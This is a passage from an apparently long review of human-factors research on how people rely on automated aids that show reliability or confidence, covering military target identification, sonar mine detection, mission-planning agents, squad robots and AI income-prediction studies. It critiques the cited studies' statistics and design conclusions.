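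The manufacturer therefore cannot supply a single reliability figure for "unknown". A unit would have to estimate the figure for each area and revise it as the population changes.

### Errors that people see, and explanations for them

Without a reliability figure, people judge an aid by the mistakes they notice. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

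Some errors damage trust more than others. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. That reaction is understandable but often wrong, because people can catch mistakes on easy targets themselves. An aid that fails only on those targets may therefore be more useful than one that fails on the same hard targets as its user.

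Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why the aid might err restored their trust in it and made them rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation such as "it sometimes mistakes a tree stump for a person" can help if the user then doubts the aid near tree stumps and trusts it elsewhere. But it can also just lead the user to excuse the errors, and an unreliable aid's errors can be explained as plausibly as a reliable one's. Such an explanation should therefore come with measured error rates, preferably separate ones for scenes with and without tree stumps.

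### Telling people how reliable "unknown" is

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire experiment in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and fired rifles with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the goggles and the system's reliability made a significant difference. The experiment varied the system's reliability, which leaves open whether telling soldiers how reliable it is helps them.

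Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested that in 2009, as part of the project that Bryant summarizes. In their simulation, 24 people decided whether to shoot at figures, with and without an identification aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was.

The study measured reliance by each person's response bias, or readiness to shoot, calculated from the rates of hits (shooting an enemy) and false alarms (shooting a friend). The best response bias depends on the share of enemies and the payoffs. People who shoot at unknown figures more readily than is best rely on the aid too much, and those who shoot less readily than is best rely on it too little.

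A person's bias could also differ from the calculated one because the person cares more about killing friendly soldiers than the payoffs assume. Comparing the same person at two reliability levels avoids this problem. If the chance that "unknown" means "enemy" rises from 60% to 80%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, and the person should need only three-eighths as strong a sign of hostility before shooting. That ratio is the same however the person weighs killing a friendly soldier against failing to shoot an enemy, because the weights cancel out.

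Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, but they adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately when the researchers disclosed it. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant infers that trust mediates between belief and reliance. The evidence for this is weak. If belief and trust correlated at 0.5, and so did trust and reliance, the expected correlation between belief and reliance would be about 0.25, which would usually go undetected in a study of 24 people.

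A second experiment varied how the user activated the aid and what form its feedback took. These differences affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. The project also concluded that an aid the soldier switches on by hand should confirm that it is on. Otherwise, a soldier who sees no "friend" signal might not know whether the aid had received no reply or had never sent a query.

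### Building reliability into the display

Soldiers who hear an aid's reliability once in a briefing have to remember it under fire, so the same project looked for ways to show it on the aid. *Beyond identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared two designs. One used a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, much like the degraded icons on tactical displays. The other showed reliability as a proportion on a continuous scale. The study also compared displays that combined reliability with the identification to ones that showed it separately.

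Bryant reports that people relied on the aid more appropriately when a single element showed both identity and reliability. This makes sense for someone who has to decide in a moment, because a separate gauge takes another glance, and a soldier who skips it sees only a plain "unknown". Sensitivity was also higher with the degrading graphic, which is more surprising, since knowing that 70% of unknown figures are enemies does not make any one of them easier to recognize. Sensitivity can still improve if reliability changes from one figure to the next, because a person who shoots more readily when it is high will hit more enemies while hitting the same number of friends. Bryant gives only the direction of these effects, so they are more useful for choosing which designs to test next than for predicting how much any of them would help.

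### Confidence figures for radar images

The rifle aid's reliability applies to a whole class of replies, but Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), gave people a confidence figure for each image. Their 41 students searched simulated radar images for a hidden enemy target among ten objects. Each image appeared for one second. A message then gave the aid's confidence that a target was present, as a number on a coloured bar (75% on red, 50% on orange or 25% on yellow). On some trials there was no aid. The students decided whether there had been a target, rated their own confidence, and learned whether they were right.

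Each student judged 96 clear images and 96 poor ones, with 24 of each kind at every confidence level and 24 of each without the aid. The confidence figures were accurate. For example, 75% of the images marked 75% contained targets. But the students were told that the figures showed how well the sensor data matched a stored template of the enemy, which is not a probability.

These are the average results for clear images. The last two rows follow from the others.

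| Displayed confidence | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a target (of 24) | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| "Target present" reports (of 24) | 18.4 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Hit rate | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 62% | 70% |

Without the aid, the false-alarm rate was 0.36. The students clearly used the figures, and the number of targets they reported was close to the true number at each level, which Spain and Bliss consider good calibration. They describe the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence and say it resembles automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of processing the evidence themselves.

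### Automation bias or good judgement?

Some extra false alarms are rational when targets are more likely. The students' hit and false-alarm rates suggest that their sensitivity averaged about 0.7, meaning that a target raised the strength of the evidence by only 0.7 standard deviations. If an observer with that sensitivity considered misses and false alarms equally bad, their false-alarm rate would have risen from about 0.03 to 0.37 to 0.90 as targets became more likely. The students' rates rose much less steeply, from 0.26 to 0.63.

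Averaging over people can make sensitivity look lower than it is, but even with a sensitivity of 1, the rational rates would be about 0.73, 0.31 and 0.05. So the students seem to have given the figures too little weight. A student who ignored the clear images and answered "present" whenever the figure was 75% and "absent" whenever it was 25% would have been right 75% of the time at those levels, compared with the students' 70%.

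This doesn't rule out automation bias in some students or on some trials. One sign of it would be lower sensitivity, because a person who relies on the figure instead of the image no longer separates targets from clutter. The averages imply lower sensitivity at 75% (0.55) than at 25% (0.86). But the image disappeared before the figure was shown, so a high figure could not have made anyone look less carefully. The drop could also have arisen because some students adjusted to the figures more than others.

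A better test would display figures that differ from the true frequency of targets. Researchers could show 75% on some images and 25% on others, although half the images in each set contained targets, and tell participants after each decision whether they were right. At first, it would be reasonable to follow the figures. A participant who still reported far more targets at 75% than at 25% after a hundred trials would be giving the figures too much weight. In the experiment by Spain and Bliss, the figures were accurate, so feedback gave the students no reason to stop following them.

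False expectations can also come from people. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. When a briefing warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts and made marginally more false alarms, but their hits did not increase significantly. If a system's designers have already used the intelligence in such a briefing to set its confidence figure, a soldier who hears the briefing and then sees a high figure may count that intelligence twice.

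### The effect of an aid's reputation

Spain and Bliss also varied the aid's reputation, which gives better evidence of bias. They described one group's aid, the "Super Contrast Detector", as highly advanced with superior test scores, and the other group's, the "Contrast Detector", as obsolete with inferior scores. The confidence figures were equally accurate for both aids.

The description made no significant difference with clear images. With poor images, it did:

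| "Target present" reports, poor images (of 24) | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid | Images with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% confidence | 20.3 | 17.8 | 18 |
| 50% confidence | 15.7 | 12.8 | 12 |
| 25% confidence | 9.0 | 10.1 | 6 |

At 75%, the extra reports were not necessarily a mistake. Someone who has barely seen the image does best to report a target every time. The reported rates imply that the "expert" group was right on 66% of these images and the "novice" group on 62%. Initially giving more weight to a system with better test scores was also reasonable.

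The result at 50% is harder to defend. If an excellent system puts the chance of a target at 50%, users have good reason to think a target is as likely to be present as absent. Yet students with the "expert" aid reported about three more targets than those with the "novice" aid, and their false-alarm rate was significantly higher, at 0.68. (The paper gives 0.58 both for the "novice" group and as the average of the two groups, so the true "novice" rate was probably nearer 0.5.) The students may have taken any message from an impressive system as a sign that it had found something. The explanation about templates could have encouraged this, because a 50% match sounds like partial evidence of a target.

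The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 20 students. At 75%, the difference in reports only just reached significance, and the difference in false alarms did not. It would also help to know whether the effect faded as the students received feedback, because a lasting effect would mean they gave the label more weight than what they had seen for themselves.

Military units should be careful how they describe a new detector to soldiers. Soldiers who hear that it is "state of the art" may rely on it most when they cannot see the target well enough to check. A briefing that gives the detector's error rates in haze, at long range and over woodland is less likely to mislead them.

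### Aids that are built to raise false alarms

Designers often make a detector deliberately over-sensitive because a missed target could be disastrous. Naval mine detection is a clear case. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to tell users about this. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but its mistakes were different:

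| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| Empty images marked (of 50) | 6 | 12 |
| Marked images that contained a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that were empty | 80% | 88% |

Everyone used both settings, but only half knew which one was in use and its false-alarm rate. The uninformed group reported mines more readily at the high setting, with a response bias of 1.01 compared with 1.12 at the low setting (lower values mean more readiness to report). The informed group's bias hardly changed, at 1.09 on the high setting and 1.12 on the low. Informed participants trusted the aid more but were not significantly better at finding mines.

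Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable because mines were equally common at both settings. But the aid marked more images at the high setting, so someone who used it well would have reported somewhat more mines there. For an unbiased person who is right 84% of the time without the aid, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, the ideal shift is about 0.05. The uninformed group shifted by 0.11 and the informed group by 0.03, so it isn't clear which was closer to good practice.

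More seriously, the aid did not improve accuracy. Participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without it, and on 81% and 82% with it. The ideal user in the same calculation would have reached about 90% at either setting. Greater trust in the aid is therefore hard to count as a success.

The wording may have limited what the informed group could learn. At the high setting, participants were told to expect false alarms on 24% of trials, but the aid marked 24% of the empty images, which made up 12% of all trials. Even with a correct false-alarm rate, users cannot work out how likely a rectangle is to contain a mine from that rate alone. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies give users this probability, known as the positive predictive value. It was 79% at the high setting because half the images contained mines. If only one image in a hundred had contained a mine,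 it would have been about 4% at the high setting and about 6% at the low setting. A figure from a test range could therefore badly mislead a crew at sea. The meaning of "unknown" similarly changes when a patrol moves from a battlefield to a town.

Other laboratory work confirms that people get less from such aids than they could. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. The 60% aid did not, but it could have helped only slightly. If the person's and the aid's errors were independent, someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach at most 85% with the 60% aid, 91% with the 85% aid and 97% with the 96% aid. Bartlett and McCarley report that in recent studies people with aids fell well short of the best possible sensitivity.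 *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* used a finer test, in which the aid gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. It compared people's results with models that combined the person's and the aid's information more or less efficiently.

One remedy is to have the software combine more of the information itself. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, gave people a task like identifying military contacts, in which they had to combine several cues and allow for how common each kind of contact was. A decision aid helped them do both better. People who struggle to adjust their threshold when targets become rarer may therefore do better if the aid adjusts it for them, provided someone keeps the aid's estimate of how common targets are up to date.

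Most of these participants were students or other novices, but Smith and colleagues studied 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor. Over more than 24 hours awake, the personnel searched realistic sonar images once without an aid and three times with one that highlighted possible targets but gave no information about its reliability. They detected targets no better with the aid than without it. However, they were alert during the unaided session, so the highlights may have offset some of the effects of fatigue.

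Participants' accuracy with the aid stayed stable as they grew more tired, but their trust in it fell, although its behaviour had not changed. Their confidence in their decisions also became a poorer guide to which ones were correct. This matters because naval operators must attach a confidence rating to each threat they report, and commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate. By the end of a long shift, the operator's confidence ratings may need checking as much as the machine's.

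## Uncertainty shown by mission planners and robots

When a mission planner gives a convoy a 62% chance of reaching a bridge on time, nobody can check the figure by observation, because the journey has not happened yet. The figure depends on assumptions about roads, weather and opponents, so it can be badly wrong even if the planner's arithmetic is right.

Suppose the convoy can take two routes. The first has a 90% chance of getting it there on time if a certain road is open and a 20% chance if the road is blocked. The second avoids that road and has a 55% chance. A planner that assumes the road is open will show 90% for the first route, while one that allows for a 40% chance of a block will show 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Both figures favour the first route, but an operator who has just heard that the road is blocked should take the second. To help with that choice, a display would have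 to show that the first route depends on the road and give its chance of success if the road is open and if it is blocked.

A mission planner's estimates of success are harder to test than an image classifier's confidence scores. Testers can check a classifier against thousands of labelled images, but a unit carries out each plan only once and seldom carries out plans with low estimates. Its records therefore contain little evidence of whether plans given a 30% chance of success would succeed 30% of the time. Developers mostly have to rely on simulations, which may share the planner's assumptions.

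Research on displays for planners often uses a US Army model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which sorts what an agent can show into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) lists these as the agent's current goals and plans, its reasoning, and its projections of what will happen, including how uncertain they are.

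### Choosing between two plans

The US Defense Department's IMPACT project developed software that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles at once. Researchers tested a simplified version on students, who directed two air, two land and two sea vehicles to protect a coastal military base. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Plan A was better in five of the eight missions. In the other three, information the agent did not have, such as an intelligence report or a change in the commander's orders, made Plan B better. The students could see this information on their screens, so they could correct the agent.

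In the first experiment, published by Mercado's team in 2016, the display showed the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasoning, or the plans with both reasoning and projections. The projections included some uncertainty. For example, an aircraft looked translucent if wind might slow it down. Chen and colleagues report that students did best with the fullest display. But *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes the fullest display's effect on performance as minimal compared with showing the reasoning alone.

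The key experiment tested uncertainty separately from the other projections. Each of 53 students used three displays. One showed the plans and the reasoning, another added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. On the third display, vehicles with uncertain abilities or arrival times looked faded on the map. A chart showed ratings of both plans for time, coverage, fuel and general capability, with hollow circles for uncertain ratings. Yellow text listed the missing information and what the agent had assumed instead.

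In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), students performed best with the display that showed everything (F(2, 104) = 10.31). The choice of display accounted for about a sixth of the variation in performance that remained after allowing for differences between students. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the agent's correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones, so it did not simply make them more compliant. Their workload did not increase significantly, but they took longer to decide.

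The students' opinions did not match their performance. They trusted the agent's analysis most when the display included uncertainty, but they trusted the agent's suggestions most, and rated the display most usable, when it showed projections without uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, likewise report that usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance rose. A designer relying only on user ratings would have removed uncertainty from the display on which people made their best decisions.

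### Was it the uncertainty that helped?

That doesn't prove that showing uncertainty improved those decisions. The researchers report pairwise differences only between the fullest display and the one with reasoning alone, so the gain could have come from the projections, the uncertainty, or both together. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, they would need a difference between the display with projections and the one that adds uncertainty to them.

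The abstract of the 2020 paper lists the three displays as basic information, basic information with reasoning, and both of these with uncertainty. It leaves out the projections, so a reader who saw only the abstract would think the last display added only uncertainty.

The first experiment cannot settle the question because it added projections and uncertainty at the same time. Comparing the two experiments doesn't settle it either, because the researchers also changed the screen layout between them. In the second experiment, students could compare the two plans on one chart instead of reading separate pie charts one after the other. Cha and colleagues think the placement of the uncertainty information also mattered, since each hollow circle was level with the yellow text that explained it.

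The students also never saw a probability that the recommended plan would work, only which inputs were uncertain and, in the text, why. Cha and colleagues consider such a display useful even without numbers, especially when it gives a reason, such as that the condition of the road near the east gate is unknown. With that reason on the screen, an operator who receives a report about the east gate can tell at once that it might change the plan.

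It is less clear how the display could have exposed errors that came from new orders. Designers can program the agent to flag missing information about the state of a road. But if the commander decides that speed no longer matters and the agent receives no message, nothing in its data indicates a gap. Suppose two of the agent's three errors in eight missions come from gaps it has flagged and the third comes from changed orders. An operator who checks only flagged plans will catch two errors and accept the third, perhaps with more confidence because that plan had no warning.

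Showing uncertainty might still have helped students catch errors caused by changed orders, though indirectly. A screen with several hollow circles could remind them that the agent works from incomplete information and make them read every alert more carefully. But a general reminder would do the same and be simpler. Researchers could test whether the display has this effect by comparing how often people catch errors from flagged gaps with how often they catch errors from changed orders. If the display helped only with the flagged gaps, operators would need a separate routine for comparing each plan with the latest orders.

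### Confidence in the recommendation itself

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about the surroundings from confidence in the agent's advice. A statement about the surroundings, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", leaves the operator to work out whether the plan is still good. A statement of confidence, such as "Highly confident in this plan", sums up everything in the agent's calculation but doesn't identify which part to check.

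The second kind was tested on 131 students, who each chose between two unmanned vehicles in 200 missions. The agent's recommendation was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training, accurately, that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance that the recommendation was right.

Students used the confidence information but did no better overall:

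| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Missions marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Missions marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

These rates imply that about 84% of decisions were correct without confidence information and 85% with it. Confidence information could add little because the students could already tell good advice from bad fairly well by checking the fuel, travel time and other details themselves. In the standard signal detection model, an ideal user with the same sensitivity would be right 87% of the time knowing only the overall reliability, and 89% knowing the confidence level as well. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of under two points.

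A confidence level is more useful the more sharply it separates good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule there but would have been a bad one if that advice had been right 60% of the time.

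Showing more of the agent's reasoning and projections had a clearer benefit. Among students who were not shown confidence information, acceptance of correct advice rose from 85% to 91%, and decisions were faster. But students were no more likely to reject wrong advice, even though the fuller display showed the agent's mistakes, such as a missing weather factor. The extra detail may have made the advice more convincing without making people check it.

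Work from 2025 has not strengthened the case for showing confidence levels. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside an aid's recommendations on collision problems. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used a similar vehicle-planning task and found that people made better use of advice when they saw more of the reasoning behind it, but that letting them choose how much to see did not help further.

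### A robot that travels with a squad

Unlike the students in IMPACT, who could study two plans before choosing one, soldiers on foot may have only a moment to look at a screen. The Army's Autonomous Squad Member project studied displays for that situation, using a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and chooses its own route to a meeting point.

The first study, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), divided 45 students into three groups. One group saw the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw zones on the map, such as rough ground or enemy shelling, that explained changes in the robot's state. The third saw all of this plus the robot's projected state at the end of the route, with uncertain zones and projections shown fainter.

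The researchers measured trust before and after the students watched the robot, on a scale from 11 to 77:

| Display | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Current state and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Current state, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the second group. Cha and colleagues conclude that explaining the robot's behaviour made it more trustworthy and that adding projections and uncertainty cancelled this advantage. The table supports this only weakly. The second and third groups ended with almost the same trust, and the third group's score fell slightly only because it had started higher. The change in trust differed across the groups by a barely significant amount (p = 0.045), and it did not differ significantly between any two groups.

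The projections and uncertainty also did not help students answer questions about what was happening, such as which resources were in good condition, how many hazard zones were visible and why a resource had dropped. None of these questions required students to know how uncertain a projection was, so the test was unlikely to reveal a benefit from showing it.

The second study did separate uncertainty from projections. Each participant watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, using four displays in turn. The fullest display included a row of squares beside a battery symbol. A solid square meant a certain loss of one level of charge, and a faint square beside it meant a possible loss of a second. According to Chen and colleagues, participants better understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state more accurately when the display included projections. Adding uncertainty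 brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with projections without uncertainty, but the slight drop when uncertainty was added was not significant, and workload was the same across all four displays.

Cha and colleagues read these results more strongly, as a sign that showing uncertainty removed the gains from the other information. They reason that the display with projections scored significantly higher than the simpler displays, whereas the one with uncertainty did not. But one display can score significantly higher than the simpler ones, and another not, even when the two differ very little from each other. Cha and colleagues also suggest that showing uncertainty may have helped people calibrate their trust, but to show that, they would have had to compare people's trust with the robot's reliability.

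The third study varied the robot's reliability but not its uncertainty. The robot sometimes misread its human companions, for example by reacting to soldiers who got down to crawl under an obstacle as if they were taking cover from enemy fire. Participants then rated it as less reliable even in later periods without errors, although this effect faded as the robot continued to behave correctly. They also became less sure of their own ability to judge its reliability, and that effect lasted. Explaining more of the robot's logic did not change their performance or workload, perhaps because the task took so little effort.

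Cha and colleagues attribute the contrast with IMPACT to time pressure, since someone who has to decide quickly has little use for information about uncertainty. That may be part of the reason, but the participants in the squad studies also had no decision that depended on the uncertainty, since they only watched the robot and answered questions. If they had been allowed to send it on a longer but safer route, the faint square beside the battery could have mattered, because a robot that may lose two levels of charge needs a bigger reserve than one that will certainly lose one.

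### Robots that forecast their own success

Some robots can estimate how well they will do a task before they start it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment in which a robot had to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a crater. Software simulated each task 100 times. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for every move and lost 100 points for falling into a crater. The software compared the scores with the lowest score the operator would accept.

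The comparison accounts for both the number of scores on each side of the minimum and their size. Suppose the minimum is zero and, of 100 runs, 80 end with 70 points and 20 end with −120. The good runs contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 and the bad ones 0.2 × 120 = 24, so the good outweigh the bad by a factor of 2.3. The robot reported the result as one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good".

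The same robot on the same ground can therefore report high confidence to one operator and low confidence to another who needs it to arrive sooner. This is appropriate because the two operators define success differently, but the label is useful only to someone who knows which requirement the software used. In the experiment, the researchers fixed the minimum at zero for everyone.

In the experiment, 155 people guided the robot over the internet. Most of the map was dark. People could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task. The robot gave no report in some tasks. In the others, its report either came from the simulations or was random, depending on the group.

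People had significantly fewer failures with reports from the simulations than with no reports, but they also aborted more tasks. The effect was small. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic implies about 0.15.

The extra aborted tasks did not necessarily show excessive caution. Each task was worth 5 points. Participants lost all 5 if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Someone who left the driving to the robot therefore did better to abort if its chance of success was below 40%. Steering by hand for 30 squares, about the width of the grid, left 2 points even with no mistakes, the same as aborting. After a report of "very bad" confidence, aborting was often the best choice available. A commander who needed the supplies delivered might value aborting less than this scoring did.

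People also tended to follow the reports when these were random and unrelated to the terrain, steering more themselves after a "bad" report and leaving more to the robot after a "good" one. They completed only about eight tasks each, which gave them little chance to notice the randomness. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned to discount an overconfident AI over 50 trials with feedback. Operators who meet a new robot on a real mission may have even less experience with its reports than these participants did.

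Accurate self-assessments raised people's stated trust in the robot only slightly, and the increases were not statistically significant. People trusted a robot that drove well far more than one that made half its moves at random. The questionnaire asked about the robot's capability and reliability, and Conlon and colleagues suspect that people rated its driving rather than its self-assessments. An operator could reasonably trust the self-assessments of a robot that drives poorly, so a display might need to help people judge the two separately.

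A forecast the robot makes at the start can also go out of date. If dust covers a sensor halfway through, the screen may still show "good confidence". In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) therefore had a simulated delivery robot compare its observations with its model's predictions as it went along. The robot made a new forecast only when a quick statistical test showed that the two differed enough. The operator does not have to follow a figure that changes every second, but the robot can react only to problems that affect what it observes. If a bridge collapsed a kilometre ahead, the robot would not make a new forecast until it got there or someone reported the collapse.

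A robot's competence can also vary from place to place. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that assessed its own competence as it moved through corridors and laboratory rooms, with a person filling gaps in its knowledge. The paper reports little work on presenting the results and lists several open problems: showing an operator where the robot is competent, dealing with uncertainty in the assessment itself, helping people adapt as the robot's competence changes, and explaining, when asked, why it cannot work somewhere.

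### The chance of meeting a requirement

Before sending a robot on a dangerous mission, such as dealing with weapons of mass destruction, an operator may want a formal check. The VIPARS program calculates the probability that a robot, given its software, hardware and surroundings, will meet a requirement such as stopping within 10 metres of a target or finishing within a set time. It can also plot this probability against every possible value of the requirement, so the operator can see how much a later deadline would raise the chance of success.

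O'Brien and Arkin, in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, tested ways to display these results. In each of five scenarios, 41 participants decided whether to send a robot or a human team. Everyone could see the full graphs, and three of the four groups also had a summary that combined all the requirements into one result, shown as a percentage, a bar or a symbol (thumbs up, thumbs down or a question mark).

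In the three scenarios where success was certain or impossible, people with a summary made the wrong choice in 3 of 96 cases, and people with only the graphs did so in 5 of 27. The format of the summary made no significant difference, in line with much of the research on tactical displays. The summaries didn't save time, because most people still studied the graphs. O'Brien and Arkin originally planned to show the summary and keep the graphs a click away. After the experiment, they recommended making the full results the main display, with the summary beside them as a check.

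The other two scenarios had no clear right answer. Of the 41 participants, 29 sent the robot when its chance of success was 70%, and 23 sent it when the chance was 30%. Of the nine who had only the graphs, seven sent it in each scenario. The scenarios also differed in what was at stake and how a human team might fare, and a 30% chance for a robot can be better than risking people's lives. Still, the choices changed less than one would expect if the percentage determined the decision.

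Participants also had a reason to discount these percentages. O'Brien and Arkin explain that VIPARS is most dependable near 0% and 100%, and that in between, small errors in the model can noticeably change the result. Suppose the model predicts that a mission will take 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, when the true average is 104:

| Deadline | Predicted chance of success | True chance |
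|---|---|---|
| 102 seconds | 66% | 34% |
| 120 seconds | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A 4% error in the average turns a likely success into a likely failure when the deadline is tight, but hardly matters when it is loose. A display could warn of this by showing the range of results that plausible errors would produce, here perhaps "34% to 66%", or how much extra time would make success nearly certain. Showing the extra time may be more useful, since a commander can sometimes move a deadline but can't improve the model.

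*PRO-SPECT* (2026) describes a planner for teams of drones and ground vehicles that lets the operator set an acceptable chance of failure, then looks for a plan that stays below that limit. The researchers ran each plan 1,000 times in simulation with random travel times, and the average failure rate stayed below the limit in every test. With a limit of 10%, plans failed 0.6% to 1.8% of the time, depending on the size of the problem. With a limit of 50%, they failed 3% to 11% of the time. The planner can also revise a plan during the mission, which kept the failure rate below the limit but had mixed effects on how long the mission took.

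These tests support the planner's calculations but not its assumptions, because real travel times may vary in ways the simulation does not include. A display must not present the limit as a forecast, because an operator who read "50% risk of failure" might reject a plan that succeeded in at least 89% of simulated runs. The display could instead show "Failed in 11% of simulated runs; your limit is 50%", which would give the operator both numbers and make clear that the first came from simulation.

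## When people follow, discount or ignore an AI's stated confidence

Most of the recent research on confidence figures uses simpler tasks than flying an aircraft or planning a mission. A volunteer considers a question, sees an AI's answer with a confidence figure, and decides what to answer. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

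### More selective but no more accurate

Much of this work responds to an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction. They then chose between their prediction and the AI's, and learned which was right. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right in similar cases, such as 8 times out of 10. The 40 cases were spread evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

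Workers who saw the AI's confidence figure chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the figure chose the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing what it was. However, seeing the confidence figure did not significantly affect the accuracy of their final answers.

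The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When the AI was very confident, the workers usually agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching. When it was unsure, the workers' own predictions were even less accurate than the AI's. The workers could see from the confidence figure when the AI was less reliable, but like an operator who finds the same boxes hard as the aid does, they had no better prediction to use instead.

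Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding the most useful fact, marital status, from the AI. This made no difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without it (83% versus 84% in general tests). Each combination of conditions had only nine workers, so the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a similar task, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 272 people predicted incomes with an AI that was right 80% of the time. People without the AI were right in 78.0% of cases, those who saw only its predictions in 79.0%, and those who also saw its confidence in 82.5%. On their own, these people were almost as accurate as the AI, so they lost less accuracy by using their own judgement when it was unsure.

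The researchers chose 40 cases in which the AI made eight errors, four with confidence below 80% and four with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the AI's predictions, those who also saw its confidence rejected more of the low-confidence errors but accepted more of the high-confidence ones. Overall, they got about 1.4 more cases right out of 40, a gain that could have disappeared if more of the errors had come with high confidence.

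### Why the US Army study found a benefit

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, also found a benefit from showing an AI's uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, they tested 445 people on predictions about income, credit or students' results. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the topic. Seeing its predictions greatly improved people's accuracy, and seeing its uncertainty as well improved accuracy a little more (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their answers also became a better guide to whether they were right.

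The researchers attribute this to the quality of the uncertainty figures. To produce them, they made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the AI's probability for each copy. They then used the true answers to calculate a Brier score for each case, and found that a score of about 0.25 separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

That check is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that was 99% confident in everything would also pass it. When there are two possible answers, the AI is right if it gives the true answer a probability above 50%, and any such probability produces a Brier score below 0.25. Marusich and colleagues also point out that nobody could use the true answers this way in practice, because the user would not have them yet.

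The experiment had other advantages. About 150 people saw uncertainty and another 150 saw only predictions, compared with 36 who saw confidence figures and 36 who did not in the 2020 experiment, and a larger sample can reveal a smaller effect. People also saw the AI's prediction straight away, without first giving their own answer, as they did in the income study that found a gain.

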